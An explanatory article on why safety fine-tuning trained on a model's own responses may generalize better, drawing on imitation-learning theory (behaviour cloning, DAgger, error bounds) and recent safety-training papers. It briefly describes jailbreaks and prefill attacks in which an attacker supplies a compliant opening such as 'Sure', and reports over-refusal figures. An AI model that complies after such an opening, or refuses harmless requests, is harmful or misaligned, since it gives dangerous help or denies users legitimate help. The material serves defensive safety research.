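# Why On-Policy Data Matters for How Well Safety Fine-Tuning Generalizes

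## What on-policy data is, and what safety fine-tuning has to achieve

In safety fine-tuning, developers teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests, to give warnings when they are needed, or to stay honest about what it knows. This follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. The examples for safety fine-tuning can be written by people, by another model, or by the model being trained. On-policy data is the strictest form of the last option, in which the model produces responses during training and developers immediately score them and train the model on them. Some researchers argue that safety learned from such data holds up better in situations the training never covered.

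### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token it knows, picks one and appends it. The text so far is the prefix: the prompt, plus whatever part of the response already exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, write the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product of these single choices:

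$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before step $t$. The model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the rule $\pi$ that turns a prefix into probabilities for the next token. After the first token, the model's input includes the tokens it has already generated.

A made-up example shows why this matters for safety. Suppose someone asks a model for help forging a prescription. The model opens with "Sure" 30% of the time and with the start of a refusal 70% of the time. It goes on to help in 95% of cases after "Sure" and in 1% after a refusal opening, which is about 29% overall. Developers then train it on human-written responses that all open as refusals, and the chance of "Sure" drops to 5%. The model now helps in roughly 6% of cases. But after "Sure" it may still help 95% of the time, because no training response started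 with that word. (The rate could change a little anyway, because the model uses the same parameters for every prefix.) Anything that brings "Sure" back, such as an odd phrasing or an attacker who supplies the word, also brings back most of the old behaviour.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give high probability to each token of a fixed set of responses. For a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$, it lowers

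$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so the model learns what to write after each prefix of the target text, and gets no direct instruction anywhere else. In imitation learning, the field that studies how machines learn by copying experts, the same recipe goes by the name of behaviour cloning. Refusal training in its simplest form is SFT on harmful requests with responses that decline them. Developers usually mix in ordinary requests with ordinary helpful answers, so that the model keeps the habit of helping.

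Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from judgements instead of demonstrations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which starts with SFT. Developers then ask people which of two responses they prefer and fit a reward model, a network that predicts those preferences by giving each response a single score. Next, the language model writes responses to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty based on KL divergence keeps the model close to where it started. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which of the two comes first.

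Preference training can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method for this, takes pairs of chosen and rejected responses and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers usually collect the pairs before training begins, and other models may have written the responses.

In distillation, a student model learns to match the behaviour of a teacher model. The student can be trained with SFT on text the teacher wrote. It can also be trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher sampled. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token.

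### Three sources of data, three separate questions

Outside data consists of responses that people or a different model wrote. Fixed self-generated data consists of responses that the model produced before training and that stay unchanged afterwards. On-policy data, in the strict sense, consists of responses sampled from the current version of the model during training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, use the strict sense. They count reference answers, teacher answers and even an earlier student's answers as off-policy relative to the current student. They also distinguish "off-policy" from "offline", which only means learning from a fixed collection of responses, whoever wrote them.

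Fixed self-generated data needs its own category, even though the model wrote it, because each update changes the model but not the data. In a 2025 experiment, the AI company Thinking Machines sampled responses from the model Qwen3-32B and then ran SFT on that same model with those responses. *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the model's instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate, although in principle it had nothing to learn. The paper's tentative explanation is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model, and from then on it trains on responses from an earlier version of itself.

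People tend to conflate three questions when they discuss on-policy data: who wrote the response, who wrote the prefixes that receive feedback, and whether the feedback comes for each token or once per response.

| Training | Who wrote the response | Whose prefixes receive feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human refusals | People | People's | Each token |
| SFT on fixed self-generated data | The model before training | The starting model's | Each token |
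| DPO on a ready-made file | Whoever filled the file | Theirs | One comparison per pair |
| RLHF | The current model | The current model's | One score per response |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | The current model's | Each token |
| SFT where a person finishes a response the model began | Both | The model's up to the handover, mixed after it | Each token from the handover on |

Thinking Machines compares the options to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach, where the only feedback is the final result. SFT on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, who makes strong moves in positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is closer to having someone grade each of the novice's own moves.

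Differences in the last column of the table are easy to overlook when reading experiments. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT on fixed self-generated answers with on-policy distillation from a frozen copy of the same model, using prompts from the same dataset. Distillation struck a better balance between safety and reasoning. But its prefixes came from the current student, and its target at each position was the teacher's whole distribution instead of a single token. We can't tell from this comparison alone which of these two changes produced the improvement.

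### Hard cases

When a person edits an answer the model has just written, every prefix up to the first edit is still the model's own. The edit itself is valuable training data because it corrects the model at a point it really reached. Everything after the edit, however, follows words the model may never have chosen. The earlier the edit, then, the less of the answer stays on-policy, and changing an opening "Sure, here is" to "I can't help with that" makes nearly all of it off-policy. Safety edits tend to fall early. Fu and colleagues compared a small model's next-token predictions with and without safety instructions on 500 harmful requests. The predictions differed most within the first ten tokens of the response, and the difference faded after about the thirtieth.

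A harder case is an answer that the model wrote under a safety instruction which the developers then removed. To build the training set in *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prepend a line telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. They sample an answer, keep it if a separate safety classifier passes it, and fine-tune the model on it without the added line. The model writes the answers itself, but the instruction changes how often it gives each one. Suppose that, without the instruction, the model responds to a request with a curt refusal 4% of the time, a long explained refusal 1% of the time, and something harmful otherwise. Curt refusals make up 80% of its safe answers. With the instruction, the figures might be 30% and 60%, so curt refusals would make up only a third of the safe answers.

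Lee and colleagues derive a bound on this distortion. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which the instruction multiplies the probability of a safe answer $y$. In the example, $w$ is 7.5 for the curt refusal and 60 for the long one. Let $V$ be the variance of $w$ divided by the square of its mean, both taken over the model's natural safe answers. Then the KL divergence of the steered mix of safe answers from the natural mix is at most $\log(1+V)$. In the example, the bound is 0.86 and the true divergence is 0.51. The distortion is zero only if the instruction multiplies the probability of every safe answer by the same factor, which seems unlikely for any instruction with a distinct tone.

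In the methods of Fu and colleagues and of *EOPSA* (2026), only the teacher, a copy of the model, receives the safety instruction. The student answers without it, and the teacher scores the tokens, so the response is on-policy in the strict sense even though the feedback comes from an instructed model. The *EOPSA* instruction ends by telling the teacher not to mention or reveal its hints, presumably because the student would otherwise learn to cite text that it never receives.

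Filtered samples from last week's version of the model are not strictly on-policy, both because they were filtered and because an older version produced them. Filtering can also change which requests remain in the dataset. Lee and colleagues tested a protocol that draws five uninstructed answers per request and keeps the request only if all five pass the safety check. If the model answers a request safely half the time, that request is kept with probability $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%. The remaining requests are mostly ones the model already answers safely, which it least needs to train on.

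Samples become less on-policy as training changes the model that generated them. Song and Zheng point out that scoring old samples again updates the feedback but not the prefixes, which still come from the earlier version of the model. Lambert notes that waiting for every sample to come from the latest weights slows training badly, so large systems use nearly on-policy data and correct for the lag. How much lag is tolerable depends on the goal. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that samples from the starting model alone were not enough to preserve a model's unrelated abilities, but that generating new samples only at the start of each pass through the data helped a great deal.

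In the remaining case, someone other than the model writes the start of the response. If a developer writes "Sure, here is how" and lets the current model continue, each new token is a fresh sample, but Song and Zheng would still not call the result on-policy, because the model did not write the opening. Safety training may still need to cover such openings, because some services let users write the start of a response and attackers use this option. On-policy sampling is always relative to a set of inputs, which the developers choose. In the safety method in *SDGO* (2025), for example, the latest version of the model writes all the responses, but the prompts include harmful requests reworked with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

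Researchers do not agree on what to call fixed self-generated data. Fu and colleagues class it as off-policy. Lee and colleagues describe their own fixed dataset as an approximation to on-policy training that drifts further off-policy as fine-tuning proceeds. *CroCo* (2026), on preference training across languages, calls preference data on-policy if the model being trained generated it. Lambert reports a still looser usage in the Tülu 3 project, which called its preference pairs on-policy because some of the responses came from the model, although the rest came from a pool of others. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, allows samples from the "current or recent" student. So two papers can both report that on-policy data helped and have tested different things. To compare them, readers need to know when the samples were drawn and from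 which version of the model.

### What counts as generalizing

Safety fine-tuning has to work on inputs that were not in the training set. The easiest case is a new harmful request in plain words. To test this, researchers give the model requests from benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongReject and measure the share of responses that a classifier labels harmful.

Deliberate attacks are harder to defend against. The attacker disguises the request, for example as fiction or a translation exercise. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful response. This rate depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts, because a fixed list of old jailbreaks mostly tests whether the model has learned the list.

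Safety behavior can also fail in a new setting without an attacker. When a model uses tools in a multi-step task, its prefix fills up with web pages, program output and its own earlier steps, and it may need to refuse partway through. Much of the evidence does not cover such tasks. Lee and colleagues, for instance, tested only single requests and left longer conversations and tool use to future work.

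Safety also has to survive later fine-tuning, because a safe model can refuse less after further training on something harmless. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) measures this loss as the rise in attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small rise is a good result only if the rate was low to begin with, since a model that yields to 60% of attacks both before and after fine-tuning shows no rise.

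A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It can refuse every plainly worded harmful request on a benchmark and still comply when a request is framed as role-play, or after further training on mathematics problems.

Two side effects should be measured alongside all of these: over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, and the safety tax, which is the loss of reasoning or other ability that safety training causes. A model that refuses everything would pass any test of harmfulness. Something close to this happened with DirectRefusal, a method Lee and colleagues ran for comparison, which trains a reasoning model to refuse at once without thinking the request through. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, it cut harmful responses on StrongReject from 66% to 12%, but it also raised refusals on a set of harmless prompts from 5% to 84% and lowered average reasoning accuracy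 from 45% to 41%.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for using on-policy data in safety training is modeled on one from imitation learning. Some of its premises are much stronger assumptions than others.

1. Outside demonstrations train the model on prefixes it rarely writes. This one is open to measurement. Lee and colleagues computed perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable, on safety data for the model Qwen3-1.7B. The model's own instructed answers came out at 1.55, and STAR-1, a dataset from a larger teacher, at 7.35. In terms of a typical token, the model gave its own text a probability of about 65% and the teacher's text about 14%.

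2. The model's errors on its own prefixes then multiply. One unusual token leads to a prefix the training never covered, where the next error is likelier, and in the classical theory the total can grow with the square of the response's length. Refusals fit this premise less comfortably than mathematics does. If the first ten tokens largely settle whether the model complies, errors have little room to pile up. Long chains of reasoning and multi-step tasks give them more.

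3. Feedback on the model's own responses removes this mismatch and changes the model less. Two claims are packed together here. One is about coverage: the feedback lands where the model really goes. The other is about side effects: training that reweights what the model already tends to write should disturb less of the rest. Either could hold without the other, and both depend on feedback that is actually good at those prefixes.

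4. Safety learned this way carries over to new prompts, attacks and tasks. This does not follow from the other three. Sampling from the model matches the training prefixes to the prompts the developers chose, and an attack or an unfamiliar task changes the prompt. To get from the third premise to the fourth, one has to suppose that a model corrected at its own decision points learns to respond to what makes a request harmful, where a model copying someone else's refusals learns more about how refusals sound. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what networks learn, and only experiments on new prompts, attacks and tasks can test it.

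## How small imitation errors add up: behaviour cloning and DAgger

The idea that a model's errors multiply when it continues from its own prefixes comes from research on driving and video games. In imitation learning, a state is whatever the learner can observe when it chooses its next action, such as the current camera image. A behaviour-cloned learner's actions determine which states come next, so one mistake can lead it to states that aren't in the demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can worsen the learner's performance.

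### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step is scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, in the states the expert reaches at that step, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over all $T$ steps. For simplicity, assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same state.

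Until the learner's first mistake, learner and expert face the same states, so the first mistake falls at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on, the worst the learner can do is pay the full cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. Its expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon T^2.$$

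One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

How close a learner comes to this limit depends on what happens after a mistake. The table gives the expected number of bad steps for a learner that errs with probability 0.001 at each step on the expert's states.

| After a mistake, the learner | $T = 100$ | $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
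| Recovers at once | 0.1 | 1 |
| Recovers after ten bad steps | about 1 | about 10 |
| Never recovers | 4.9 | 368 |
| Upper limit, $\epsilon T^2$ | 10 | 1,000 |

If the learner never recovers, step $t$ is bad whenever at least one mistake has happened by step $t$, which has probability $1-0.999^t$. Summing this probability over all steps gives the figures in the table. Making the task ten times longer makes the expected number of bad steps about 75 times larger. The growth then slows because most runs have already failed. At 1,000 steps the upper limit is uninformative, since a run can't have more bad steps than it has steps.

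All of these learners would score 99.9% when tested on the expert's states, so the test can't distinguish between learners that recover from a mistake and learners that keep failing after one.

Some problems do have this quadratic growth, so no better proof could remove it from the general result. An example by Kääriäinen from sequence prediction, the setting closest to text, has the same growth while $\epsilon$ is small. Its formula matches a learner that copies a wrong symbol forward until a second error happens to correct it. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000.

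### Letting the learner drive while the expert labels

The obvious remedy is to show the learner what to do in the states that its own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy on them.
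2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

In the simplest version of DAgger, the expert labels states but never acts. When the learner makes a mistake, it keeps going, and the expert labels the states that follow too. The expert can also make some of the decisions in early rounds, with its share shrinking towards zero in later ones. After the last round, the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

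Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a floating track that a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the correct steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

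In Super Mario Bros., the behaviour-cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed Mario standing right next to one. DAgger added those positions to the training data, but it added a great many of them because an early policy could spend much of a run stuck in the same place. Letting the expert make some of the early decisions raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,200 long, possibly because it freed Mario to reach a wider variety of positions.

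DAgger also collects more labels as it runs, so the number of labels, rather than whose states they describe, could explain its success. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the two explanations in a robotics task. With 26,373 labels each, training on the expert's states gave 66.7% success, and training on states the student had visited gave 87.8%. Increasing the labels on expert states to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8%.

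### When recovery is possible

DAgger's guarantee depends on $u$, which Ross and colleagues define as the largest extra penalty that one wrong action can cause, from any state the learner might reach, if the expert then takes over for the rest of the task. If a driver can bring a drifting car back to the middle of the road within five steps, $u$ is at most about 5. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ is close to the number of steps remaining.

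The proof compares the learner with a series of hybrids, in which the learner makes the first few decisions and the expert makes the others. Handing one more decision to the learner changes the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the learner gets that decision wrong. After $T$ such changes, the learner makes every decision, and the total extra cost is at most

$$u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

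Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate on its own states, which DAgger trains it to reduce. If the expert can always recover within a fixed number of steps, the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If recovery is impossible, as for a car already in the air, expert labels don't help. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound becomes $\epsilon T^2$ again, no better than for behaviour cloning.

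The condition concerns the expert's ability to recover, but the learner still has to learn how to recover. The guarantee assumes that some policy the learner can represent would imitate the expert well across all the states collected. Ross and colleagues also assume a training method whose average loss is guaranteed to approach that of the best single policy in hindsight, a guarantee that large neural networks generally lack. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect an improvement in language models, but it does not guarantee one.

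### From driving to text

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning with prefixes as states and tokens as actions. Each action only appends a token to the prefix. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out that during training, the next prefix comes from the reference response, whatever the model predicts. The model is therefore not trained to detect its own earlier errors. When it generates text, however, it has to continue from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and they disagree about how much harm it does.

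He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found very little evidence that errors build up as a language model generates text. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue two kinds of prefix, real article text and text the model had written itself. If errors build up, the continuations of real text should be clearly better, and the gap should widen as prefixes get longer. On automatic quality scores, the gap was about 1% or less and did not clearly widen as prefixes grew from 20 to 60 words. Human ratings differed by about 1% for quality and about 3% for how well the continuation fitted the prefix.

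He and colleagues then damaged the prefixes on purpose. Scrambling the word order lowered one quality score by roughly 6 to 10%, but the effect faded as the model kept writing, which they call self-recovery. This corresponds to the upper rows of the table above, where a mistake affects only a few steps.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied the limits from imitation learning to text, where total error should lie between $T\epsilon$, if errors never compound, and $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between a reference model's probability for a token and the tested model's. The tested model was a small GPT-2, and the reference was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Across 20,000 prompts and texts of up to 512 tokens, accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length.

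Total error was between 25% and 70% above the $T\epsilon$ floor, depending on how the model picked its tokens. This is far below the worst case, which for a text of 500 tokens would be 500 times the floor. (That worst case assumes a cost of at most 1 per step, and a log ratio can exceed 1.) Always picking the most probable token gave 61% excess error and a lot of repetition, while ordinary random sampling gave 39%. The model's error rate on reference text is the same either way, so training alone can't account for the accumulation.

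The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Arora and colleagues followed much longer texts and used a log ratio, which penalizes a few badly misjudged tokens far more heavily than the scores He and colleagues used. Together, the results suggest that small pretrained models drifted on their own output, but far more slowly than the worst case allows.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a starker argument. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that this treats errors as independent, whereas each token a transformer produces depends on its earlier output, and its error rate can fall at some points in a text.

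Earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the simple task of keeping a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, and planted wrong answers in the record of the model's earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. With a clean record, the largest models they tested stayed nearly perfect up to that turn, but planted errors still made them less accurate. The exceptions were Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which did equally well whatever the record contained. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the models' tendency to produce text similar to what came before, or that the models may have ignored their earlier answers, which they never mentioned in their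 reasoning.

Drift also shows up in agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that the states an agent reaches differ more and more from those in its training data as a task goes on. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the teacher. They measured the KL divergence between student and teacher on states the student reached. During SFT on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 with further training. With a version of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. On a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, their 8-billion-parameter student solved 23.4% after SFT and 29.8% after DAgger.

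On-policy distillation, in which the student took every turn, fell in between at 26.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak student's early runs go wrong so quickly that the teacher's guidance is wasted on situations that are already beyond recovery. In their version of DAgger, the teacher takes many of the early turns, much as the expert got Mario past obstacles where he was stuck.

### Errors, recovery and labels in refusal training

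To apply this theory to refusals, we have to decide what counts as an error. The classical $\epsilon$ counts every disagreement with the expert, but most disagreements about how to word a refusal are harmless. A model can phrase every sentence differently from its teacher, writing "I can't help" instead of "I'm sorry", and still refuse every time. The errors that matter for safety are tokens that make a harmful answer much more likely, such as an opening "Sure" or, in a reasoning model, the start of a plan to comply.

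Recovery means returning to a safe answer from there. A response that begins "Sure, here is how" can continue with "actually, I can't help with this", and almost no harm is done if the dangerous details haven't appeared yet. Once they have, a refusal in the next sentence doesn't undo the harm. So $u$ is small early in a harmful response and large later on. If users see only the final answer, a reasoning model can recover as late as the end of its reasoning.

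Labels are easier to produce here than in driving, because much the same refusal works after almost any harmful opening, whereas the right steering depends on exactly where the car is. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this fact. Its method searches for the partial response that the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains the model to produce the original refusal from that point. DAgger would instead use the partial responses that the model actually writes, rather than searching for the worst ones.

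A teacher model can also supply the labels, but only if it recovers after a bad start. Suppose it refuses nearly every harmful request, but helps as readily as the student does once the response begins with "Sure". Its labels would then teach the student to keep helping. The teacher's record on ordinary prompts would not reveal this problem, because the teacher seldom writes "Sure" there.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a guard model, a separate classifier that checks a reasoning model's text token by token. When the guard flags the reasoning as unsafe, the method stores the text before the first flagged token as a starting point. Training later restarts the model from these points and gives it a reward of 1 if the final response is safe and 0 otherwise. The oldest starting points drop out as new ones arrive, so the collection stays current as the model changes. As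 in DAgger, the model's own mistakes determine which situations it trains on. Unlike DAgger's expert, the guard doesn't supply the correct next token, so the model has to learn to recover by trial and error.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a method from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), which also trains models to recover, but from unsafe reasoning that other models wrote. On the WildJailbreak set of jailbreak prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 70.5% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, 74.9% after training on other models' unsafe reasoning, and 91.3% after training on its own. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the last two figures were much closer, at 93.0% and 94.6%. The two methods also choose their restart points differently, so who wrote the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

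### Bounded harm and early decisions

The quadratic bound has a more basic problem when applied to refusals. It assigns a penalty of up to 1 to every step after a mistake, so the total penalty for a harmful answer can grow with its length. But working instructions for a poison are not ten times worse if they are ten times longer. It is more natural to give the whole response a single penalty, 0 if it is safe and at most 1 if it is harmful.

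With that change, the derivation above loses a factor of $T$. Expected extra harm is at most the probability of making any mistake at all, which is at most $\sum_t \epsilon_t = \epsilon T$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the general form, $R\,T\epsilon$ up to a constant, where $R$ is the most that a whole run can gain or lose. Setting $R = T$ gives the quadratic bound, and setting $R = 1$ gives the linear one. For the learner that never recovers, 4.9 bad steps become a 9.5% chance of one harmful response, and 368 bad steps become a 63% chance. (Foster and colleagues also prove that the logarithmic loss used in SFT can avoid the quadratic growth if the student can represent the teacher exactly, a result that *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds does not carry over to students that can't.)

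DAgger can still help when harm is bounded, but its advantage no longer comes from length. A single slip can now add at most 1 to the total harm, so $u$ is at most 1, and DAgger's bound of $uT\epsilon$ is lower than behaviour cloning's only to the extent that the teacher can turn a slip back into a refusal. If the teacher does this 99% of the time even from the worst state, $u$ is 0.01. This doesn't mean DAgger would cause a hundredth of the harm, because the two bounds use $\epsilon$ measured on different states.

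Errors may also have little time to build up in refusals, since Fu and colleagues found that safety instructions matter early in a response. Suppose each of the first ten tokens has a 0.001 chance of turning the response harmful, and later tokens have none. The total risk is then at most 1%, however long the response is.

Training on the model's own mistakes can still help when errors don't accumulate, as the earlier forged-prescription example shows. After training on human-written refusals, that model still helped about 6% of the time, mostly after opening with "Sure". Suppose further training on its own "Sure" openings cut how often it went on to help from 95% to 10%. The total would fall to about 1.5%, even if the model said "Sure" as often as before. All of the improvement would come from training on an opening that the human-written refusals left out.

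Task length matters more when harm accumulates. An agent that forwards private records one at a time does more damage with each message, and a long answer that builds on an invented fact can mislead the reader again in every paragraph. In such cases $R$ grows with the length of the task, and if the model also tends not to recover after an error, the quadratic bound becomes relevant again. The bound is therefore a better guide to long agent tasks and to honesty in long answers than to the single-turn refusals that most safety benchmarks measure.

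## Which teachers make learning from one's own responses worthwhile in theory

The quadratic bound limits how much harm a given error rate per token can cause, but it doesn't show how many demonstrations a student needs to lower that rate. For the log loss that SFT uses, Foster and colleagues proved that this number need not grow with the length of the task if the total reward is bounded and the student can represent the teacher exactly. This is the main objection to explaining the value of on-policy data by compounding errors. If the result holds for language models, on-policy data is worth collecting only with teachers that break one of the theorem's assumptions, or for reasons unrelated to length.

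### Counting responses instead of tokens

The core of the argument is short if the teacher and all candidate students are deterministic, so that each always gives the same response to the same prompt. Take a candidate whose response differs from the teacher's, anywhere at all, on 1% of prompts. The chance that it matches all of 1,000 demonstrations is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, so the data almost certainly rule it out. More generally, a candidate that differs on a fraction $p$ of prompts matches $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose training picks from a set $\Pi$ of candidates that includes the teacher. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations has

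$$p \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Length doesn't appear, because a demonstration counts as one response whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand.

The classical proof picks up a factor of $T$ when it moves from the teacher's prefixes to the student's. For whole responses, this move adds no such factor. Student and teacher write the same text until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is writing. The student may do very badly after that point, but the bound already counts a loss of $R$, the most that a whole run can lose, for any disagreement.

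Real models assign probabilities to many responses. The log loss copes with this because the token losses add up to the log loss of the whole response, so SFT is already fitting the distribution of whole responses. For a deterministic teacher, Foster and colleagues show that the student's expected total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, $\delta = 0.05$ and $R = 1$, this comes to 1.4%, for responses of 20 tokens or 2,000.

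The theorem assumes that the teacher is realizable, meaning that one of the candidates behaves exactly like it. The total reward must be bounded, as it is when responses are scored only as safe or harmful. The student must also share parameters across steps, as transformers do. If it had a separate rule for each position, every added token would increase the number of candidates, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$, and DAgger could then need less data. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best-fitting candidate, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

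Length can still matter if longer tasks need more complex students. Foster and colleagues trained small transformers to close a string of open brackets in the right order. As the strings grew, the students fell further behind the teacher, and the teacher's network also became more complex by the researchers' measure. Length made little difference in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where a longer run only requires more of the same behavior.

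A teacher whose answers to the same prompt vary randomly is harder to copy, because the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. But the size of the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term depends on how much the teacher's total reward varies between responses. A safety teacher might word its refusals in many ways, but if they are all safe and so earn the same reward, this term disappears.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can beat behaviour cloning across all realizable problems, though one can still do better on particular problems. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a well-chosen second action makes up for any first one. Behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can skip it and learn the second step. They call the example somewhat contrived, but refusals resemble it a little, because a teacher's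 choice of opening words is complicated but unimportant, and turning any opening into a refusal may be easy.

### Teachers the student cannot represent

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that on-policy training gains its advantage when realizability fails, meaning that no setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. They first checked the case where realizability holds, training a model with reinforcement learning and then using the trained model as the teacher and the original as the student. Such a setting exists in this case because the two models share an architecture.

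They did this for GSM8K's school math problems, DeepScaleR's harder problems, and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers into a target (8, 3, 2 and 1 make 24 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1)). On all three, SFT on the teacher's solutions matched the teacher's accuracy, and on-policy distillation from the same teacher was no more accurate than SFT and learned no faster. Both methods also matched the teacher on Countdown puzzles with numbers up to 125 and targets up to 300, although the training puzzles only went up to 100 for both.

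SFT did much worse on demonstrations from other sources. The Countdown demonstrations were ready-made correct solutions, and the GSM8K ones came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. The students performed well below these sources, and the Countdown gap was even wider outside the training range. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data, rather than SFT itself, cause poor generalization.

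That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. Zhang and colleagues did not compare SFT and on-policy distillation using a teacher the student can't represent. They rely on earlier work for the claim that on-policy distillation does better with such a teacher. They also infer from the nature of the outside sources that these are unrealizable, and ready-made solutions differ from a model's own reasoning in format as well as difficulty.

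Their theory explains how the advantage could arise even when a response is a single action and errors can't accumulate. In honesty training, for example, a teacher might know the answer to an obscure question and give it 99% of the time, and say "I'm not sure" the other 1%. The student doesn't know the answer and can't work it out, so its best honest response is "I'm not sure". But only 1% of the demonstrations contain that response, and the rest teach the student to state confidently something it doesn't know.

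Zhang and colleagues measure this mismatch with a coverage coefficient, $C$. It is the largest factor by which the best available student exceeds the teacher in the probability of some response. Here $C$ is 100. They prove that in the worst case any method that learns only from the teacher's responses has an error of at least the order of

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{n}\right\},$$

so the student needs about a hundred times as much data. A realizable teacher has $C = 1$.

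If the student writes the responses, it can try "I'm not sure" itself. The teacher gives that response a probability of 1%, which is low but still far above the probability it gives to an invented answer. The cost now depends on how often the student already writes the good response, instead of how often the teacher does. (This guarantee improves only with $\sqrt{n}$, so it isn't better for every amount of data.)

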